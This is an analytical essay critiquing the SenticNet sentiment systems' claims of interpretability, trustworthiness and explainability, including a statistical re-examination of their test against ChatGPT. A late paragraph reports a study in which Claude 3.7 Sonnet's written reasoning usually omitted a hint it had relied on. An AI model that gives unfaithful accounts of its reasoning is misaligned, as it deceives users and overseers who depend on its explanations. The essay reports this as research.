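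Under Rudin's distinction, version 7 is mostly interpretable by design, because the system derives its labels from the definitions rather than using them to explain a hidden classifier. This holds as long as the stored labels are up to date. If an editor changed the definition of KILL but forgot to recalculate the label for MURDER, the system would display reasoning that had not produced its answer.

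XLNet's opacity is also less damaging than it first seems, because users of SenticNet 7 work with the entries in the knowledge base that XLNet helps to build. Similarly, people can read a decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no questions that leads to an answer, without knowing why the computer that built it picked those questions. It would be fair to say that users can inspect the groupings, but "fully transparent" is too strong for the process that produced them.

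### Trustworthy

The group calls SenticNet 7 trustworthy because its labels come with a confidence score. This is the weakest of the five definitions. Neural classifiers routinely output a probability for each label, so by this standard many of the black boxes the group criticises would be trustworthy too.

A confidence score deserves trust only if it is calibrated, meaning that the stated confidence matches how often the answers are right. Of 100 answers given with 90% confidence, about 90 should be correct. If only 70 are, the score is misleading, and users might be better off without it. A common way to measure the mismatch is to sort the answers into groups with similar confidence and calculate:

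calibration error = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b, and N is the total. Suppose a system gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and gets 70 right, then gives another 100 at 60% and gets 60 right. The first group is off by 20 percentage points and the second by nothing. Since each group contains half the answers, the error is 10 points.

A useful confidence score has to be calibrated, but it also has to be lower for answers that are more likely to be wrong. A system that is right 80% of the time and assigns 80% confidence to every sentence is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help users find its mistakes.

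Confidence is different from the strength of a feeling. SenticNet also gives concepts a score from −1 to 1 for how negative or positive they are, according to sentibank. "Acceptable" is only mildly positive, but a system could classify it as positive with near certainty.

Cambria and colleagues again call the successor system, SenticNet 8, trustworthy because of its confidence scores. But they evaluate it by accuracy and by average recall (the share of each class that the system finds, averaged over the classes), and neither measure uses those scores. They judge ChatGPT by a different test, calling it untrustworthy because it is only as good as its training data and often lacks common sense. That is a more sensible test of trust than whether a system provides confidence scores, but SenticNet should have to meet it too. A knowledge base is also only as good as the facts and definitions that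 people and networks put into it.

### Explainable

Cambria and colleagues define an explainable system as one whose outputs are linked to emotions and to the words that convey them. In the example, SenticNet 7 links the negative label to fear, anger and sadness, and links those emotions to "murdered". Version 7 also labels concepts with all 24 Hourglass emotions, whereas earlier versions used eight general moods, according to sentibank.

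The definition doesn't require the explanation to be correct. SenticNet defines MURDER as KILL(PERSON), which leaves out intent. A storm that kills a sailor also fits KILL(PERSON), so the chain would lead to anger towards the storm. Part of the explanation would then be wrong, even though the negative label would be right.

In other cases the label would be wrong too. "The comedian killed the audience" is praise, but if the system took "killed" literally, it would label the sentence negative and show a clear derivation from KILL to TERMINATE. The derivation would accurately describe how the system reached its answer, but it would rest on the wrong sense of the word, and its clarity might even make users more confident in the mistake.

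Cambria can reply that this is when readable reasoning is most useful. A developer who gets only a wrong label from a neural classifier has to guess at the cause. With SenticNet, the developer would see that "killed" had been read literally and could add "kill audience" as a positive concept. More training might fix the same error in a neural network, but it could also change the answers to other sentences in ways that are hard to predict. A new entry in SenticNet affects only the phrases that match it. Changing the definition of KILL would affect MURDER and everything else that depends on KILL, but the developer could follow the links to see in advance what would change.

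This is a good reply, though someone still has to find the errors. Checking all 300,000 concepts at a minute each would take 5,000 hours. It makes more sense to start with the definitions, because there are far fewer of them and a mistake in one spreads to many words. Another way to find errors is to examine the texts the system misclassified, which made up almost 23% of its hardest dataset. The derivations could help to show which mistakes come from a bad entry and which, such as missed sarcasm, can't be fixed by changing an entry.

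## Reception and the later test against ChatGPT

Other researchers cite and reuse SenticNet, but few seem to have tested it. The website Paper Digest, which ranks papers by influence, placed the SenticNet 6 paper by Cambria and colleagues third among papers from the same 2020 conference in a March 2026 list. Cambria's overall citation count is a poorer guide to SenticNet's influence. His 307 papers had 26,480 citations by February 2024, according to Exaly's *Erik Cambria* (2024), but none of the top four is about a version of SenticNet. The most cited, with 2,089 citations, is a review of deep learning for language.

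Researchers can use sentibank to load versions of SenticNet from 2010 to 2022 with one line of Python. According to sentibank's documentation, most of the evidence for SenticNet comes from comparisons with other dictionaries. The first compared it with SentiWordNet on 2,000 opinions from patients. Of the opinions SenticNet marked as positive, 79% were positive, and it found 58% of all the positive ones. The figures for SentiWordNet were 53% and 46%.

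### Repeated claims and a wider review

Bouneffouf and Aggarwal (2022), in *Survey on Applications of Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence*, cover fields from healthcare to robotics. Their section on natural language processing is a single paragraph about SenticNet 7. They end it by calling the system unsupervised, reproducible, interpretable, trustworthy and explainable, without examining any of these claims. *Emotions in the Loop* gave a similar endorsement in 2025. The claims in both works go back to the SenticNet 7 paper and are not separate findings. Published criticism appears to be very rare, as do independent evaluations of versions 6 and 7 from 2025 and 2026.

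Hamilton, Nayak and colleagues (2022) provide some outside evidence on the broader argument for neurosymbolic AI in *Is Neuro-Symbolic AI Meeting its Promise in Natural Language Processing?* They narrowed 21,462 search results to 59 studies and recorded whether each reported meeting five goals: reasoning, coping with unfamiliar kinds of data, interpretability, learning from less data, and transfer to new domains.

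Only 20 of the 59 studies reported interpretability. The share was higher, 48%, among systems that reason explicitly with rules or logic, the kind Cambria recommends. This gives his argument some support, but about half the teams that used explicit reasoning did not claim interpretability. Hamilton and colleagues relied on what each study reported, so their figures measure claims of interpretability. Some teams may have built readable systems without mentioning it because they had other aims.

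The 59 papers that Hamilton and colleagues reviewed do not include SenticNet, but they do include two others that Cambria co-wrote, one on semi-supervised learning for social media and one on fuzzy logic for sentiment analysis. Hamilton and colleagues credited both with reasoning and neither with interpretability. They considered whether the field was keeping its promises and concluded that "we are not there yet". They could not compare the systems' accuracy because nearly every team had used a different dataset.

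### How SenticNet 8 works

The group responded to large language models with SenticNet 8 (2024), which has 400,000 concepts. Cambria and colleagues describe three stages of simplification. The first reduces words to their base forms, such as "bought" to "buy". The second replaces them with primitives, so that "purchase" becomes BUY(x). The third represents BUY(x) as a change over time, in which one person has money and another has x, and then they swap.

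The second stage contains the classifier. Take an invented tweet, "Finally purchased this phone and I adore it":

1. A pretrained language model turns each word into a vector. Two attention networks, one on top of the other, then give each word a weight for how much it contributes to the label.
2. From the words with the highest weights, perhaps "purchased" and "adore", the system picks those whose vectors are farthest on average from their candidate primitives. It treats these as the words with the most varied meanings.
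3. Another network replaces each of these words with the primitive whose vector is closest to it in this context.
4. The classifier reads the rewritten tweet and outputs a probability for each label.

During training, the system tries several primitives for each word and gives each one a weight:

θ = β · P²

Here P is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label after the replacement, and β is a constant. If β is 1, a primitive that brings P to 0.9 gets a weight of 0.81, and one that leaves it at 0.3 gets 0.09. The network therefore learns to favor primitives that help the classifier. These will often have the right meaning, but a primitive with the wrong meaning and the right polarity could get just as high a weight.

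This design weakens the case for calling the system interpretable. SenticNet 7 derived the negative label for "murdered" from a chain of written definitions, whereas in SenticNet 8 a neural network produces the label. A user can read the rewritten tweet and spot a bad substitution, but can't follow the step from the tweet to "positive". Cambria and colleagues still call the system "fully interpretable" and define the term much as they did in 2022.

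They no longer call it unsupervised. For sentiment, SenticNet 8 learned from 1,440,144 labelled tweets, and the group used another 159,856 for tuning.

### A lead of 12 tweets

The group tested SenticNet 8 on 359 tweets from the Sentiment140 collection. It scored 88.80%, ahead of ChatGPT at 85.51% and RoBERTa, a refined version of BERT, at 85.07%. A classifier based on simple word counts scored 82.54%, and one that averaged word vectors scored 79.41%.

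ChatGPT had no training on the labelled tweets. The group asked it to guess whether each tweet was positive, neutral or negative, and added that the guess did not have to be correct. None of the 359 tweets was neutral, so "neutral" was always a wrong answer.

The ChatGPT scores are within a tenth of a point of those in Amin, Cambria and Schuller's *Will Affective Computing Emerge from Foundation Models and General AI?* (2023), and the prompts and test set sizes are the same. In that study, the researchers entered every question by hand, using the version of ChatGPT released on 30 January 2023. The 2024 paper therefore compared SenticNet 8 with an early version of ChatGPT, and came out after OpenAI had released GPT-4.

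SenticNet 8's lead of 3.29 percentage points amounts to about 12 tweets. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent samples, the gap in standard errors is:

(0.8880 − 0.8551) / √(0.8880 · 0.1120/359 + 0.8551 · 0.1449/359) ≈ 1.3

Researchers usually want a lead of about two standard errors before they rule out chance. However, both systems classified the same tweets, so a paired comparison would be more sensitive. SenticNet 8 got about 40 tweets wrong. If ChatGPT got no more than 12 of those right, SenticNet 8's lead would pass the usual threshold. Cambria and colleagues don't report how many of those tweets ChatGPT got right, or any significance test.

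Even a real lead over ChatGPT would not show that SenticNet 8's symbolic component helped, because training alone could have produced that lead. In *A Wide Evaluation of ChatGPT on Affective Computing Tasks*, Amin, Mao and colleagues (2023) tested models on 2,500 other tweets from the same collection. A purely neural classifier, built on RoBERTa and trained on 100,000 tweets, reached 88.74% accuracy, compared with 84.09% for GPT-4 and 80.54% for GPT-3.5. Its lead over GPT-4 was larger than SenticNet 8's lead over ChatGPT, and its accuracy was almost the same as SenticNet 8's, although the two were tested on different tweets.

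SenticNet 8's lead over RoBERTa in its own test is somewhat better evidence for primitives, since both were trained on the same tweets. But the RoBERTa classifier in that test was weak, reducing each tweet to a single fixed vector before classifying it, while the 2,500-tweet study used the whole sequence of vectors. Running SenticNet 8's network without the substitutions would have shown what the primitives add, but the group reported no such run.

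The test against ChatGPT also left out SenticNet 7. Both systems can classify tweets without labelled examples, so testing them on the same tweets would have compared the two approaches more fairly.

### Figures that cannot both be right

The group also tested whether the systems could judge personality from what people said in 15-second videos. The test set had 509 transcripts, marked high or low on each of five traits. The paper gives accuracy and recall averaged over the two classes.

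For openness, the paper reports that SenticNet 8 had an accuracy of 67.91% and an average recall of 78.27%, but both scores can't be right if 333 transcripts are high and 176 are low. An accuracy of 67.91% means about 346 correct answers. Average recall is highest if as many of these as possible fall in the smaller class, where each one counts for more. If SenticNet 8 got all 176 low transcripts right, it got about 170 of the 333 high ones right, or 51%, which gives an average recall of 75.5%. An average recall of 78.27% would require an accuracy of at least 71.6%.

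In general, if a is the accuracy, N the number of transcripts, s the size of the smaller class and l the size of the larger one, the limit is:

highest average recall = ½ · (1 + (a·N − s) / l)

The results for all five traits exceed it.

| Trait | Accuracy | Highest possible average recall | Reported average recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Openness | 67.91% | 75.5% | 78.27% |
| Conscientiousness | 65.97% | 69.7% | 79.92% |
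| Extraversion | 63.19% | 68.2% | 72.76% |
| Agreeableness | 67.86% | 75.9% | 79.93% |
| Neuroticism | 64.53% | 67.1% | 77.54% |

The two sets of figures cannot both be correct given the paper's class counts. A smaller problem is that SenticNet 8's accuracies on the other two tasks do not correspond to whole numbers of correct answers. Its sentiment accuracy is 88.80% on 359 tweets, but 318 correct answers would give 88.58% and 319 would give 88.86%. Its accuracy of 99.34% on 496 posts in a suicide detection test has the same problem.

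If the personality accuracies are right, they are modest. Answering "high" every time would score 65.4% on openness and 66.8% on agreeableness, and SenticNet 8 did only 2.5 points and 1 point better, respectively. RoBERTa was more accurate than SenticNet 8 on extraversion, at 66.09%, despite the abstract's claim of higher accuracy than all four rivals.

Among the tasks with consistent averages, ChatGPT appears to trail by the most on the suicide test, scoring 92.71% against 99.34%. The gap is too large to put down to chance, but the labels favour trained systems. Posts from the Reddit forums SuicideWatch and depression count as suicidal and posts from a forum for teenagers count as not suicidal, so a trained classifier can learn to tell the forums apart. The group asked ChatGPT whether the writer had a suicidal tendency, so a correct "no" for someone who was depressed but not suicidal counted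 as an error.

### Do attention weights explain a label?

Researchers have disputed since 2019 whether attention weights like those in SenticNet 8 explain anything. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied a network that had correctly classified a film review as negative. Its highest weights included the one on "waste", which seems a good explanation. But they found that a very different set of weights, with the emphasis on "was", gave the same prediction, and the two words cannot both be mainly responsible for it.

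They also measured how well the weights agreed with other measures of each word's importance, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. For film reviews from SST, agreement was about 0.4 in a network that reads words in sequence and 0.69 in a simpler one that processes each word separately. The sequential network probably scored lower because its vector for "waste" also carries information about the surrounding words. The language model inside SenticNet 8 also mixes information about surrounding words into each word's vector.

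Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that whether attention is an explanation depends on what counts as one. They showed that alternative weights like those Jain and Wallace had found performed poorly on a simple diagnostic test, and concluded that attention could still be useful.

Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe how the dispute led researchers to separate plausible explanations from faithful ones, a distinction Cambria adopted in 2023. Highlighting "waste" is plausible because people would choose the same word. Researchers have to intervene to learn whether it is also faithful. If it is, removing the parts highlighted as important should change the result a lot, and removing the others should change it little.

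The group could have applied this test to SenticNet 8. If the system highlights "adore" in the invented tweet, deleting "adore" should lower the probability of "positive" much more than deleting "phone". The weights do control which words the system may replace with primitives, but a word can be eligible for replacement without having determined the label.

### What language models have changed

In 2020, Cambria and colleagues expressed the common view that machine learning was useful only for making a "good guess" from past experience. In 2022, Hamilton and colleagues illustrated this view with a story about a dining table too wide for a doorway. GPT-3's continuation was to saw the door in half and remove the top, which they took as clear proof that the model was incapable of common sense.

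The description no longer fits. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. In 2025 an experimental language model from OpenAI solved five of six. The Olympiad problems were new, so the systems could not have copied the answers from past data. AI systems have since solved open problems in research mathematics. Cambria and colleagues had hoped in 2024 that later versions of ChatGPT would overcome its limitations, but their warning that "it may not happen so soon" was too pessimistic about reasoning ability.

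AlphaProof also offers some support for combining neural networks with symbolic methods. It writes its proofs in Lean, a formal language, so a program can check each step against explicit rules of logic. People can trust a proof without knowing how the model found it. Sentiment analysis has no equivalent check, because no set of rules settles whether a tweet is positive.

The complaint that neural networks are opaque has held up better. Kadem and Zheng start from the premise that networks are becoming more capable while people still do not understand how they work. Researchers have made progress by switching off individual attention heads, the components that each compute one set of attention weights, and measuring what changes. Most of the 144 heads in BERT mattered little on their own, but that result is hard to interpret because one head may compensate for the loss of another. Still, researchers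 have used such interventions to suppress toxic outputs, so they can gain some control over a network without translating it into symbols.

Language models can also explain their answers in words, which a classifier like BERT cannot do. Cambria's group called ChatGPT unexplainable without testing its explanations. In their 2,500-tweet study, Amin and colleagues told the models not to write an explanation. A written explanation may be plausible without being faithful to how the model reached its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with hints to the answer. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time. A model's stated reasons for a sentiment label could leave out the real cause in the same way, though the questions in this study were not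 about sentiment.

Language models did well on sentiment in the study by Krugmann and Hartmann, but in 2023 they still had difficulty with sarcasm, a common cause of SenticNet 6's errors. In the test by Amin and colleagues, GPT-4 identified sarcastic headlines with 66.66% accuracy, compared with 90.66% for the trained classifier. The models tested are now several generations old. Direct comparisons between current language models and sentiment lexicons seem to be lacking, so the size of any gap today is unknown. A lexicon remains far cheaper to run, and its entries stay fixed until someone edits them.
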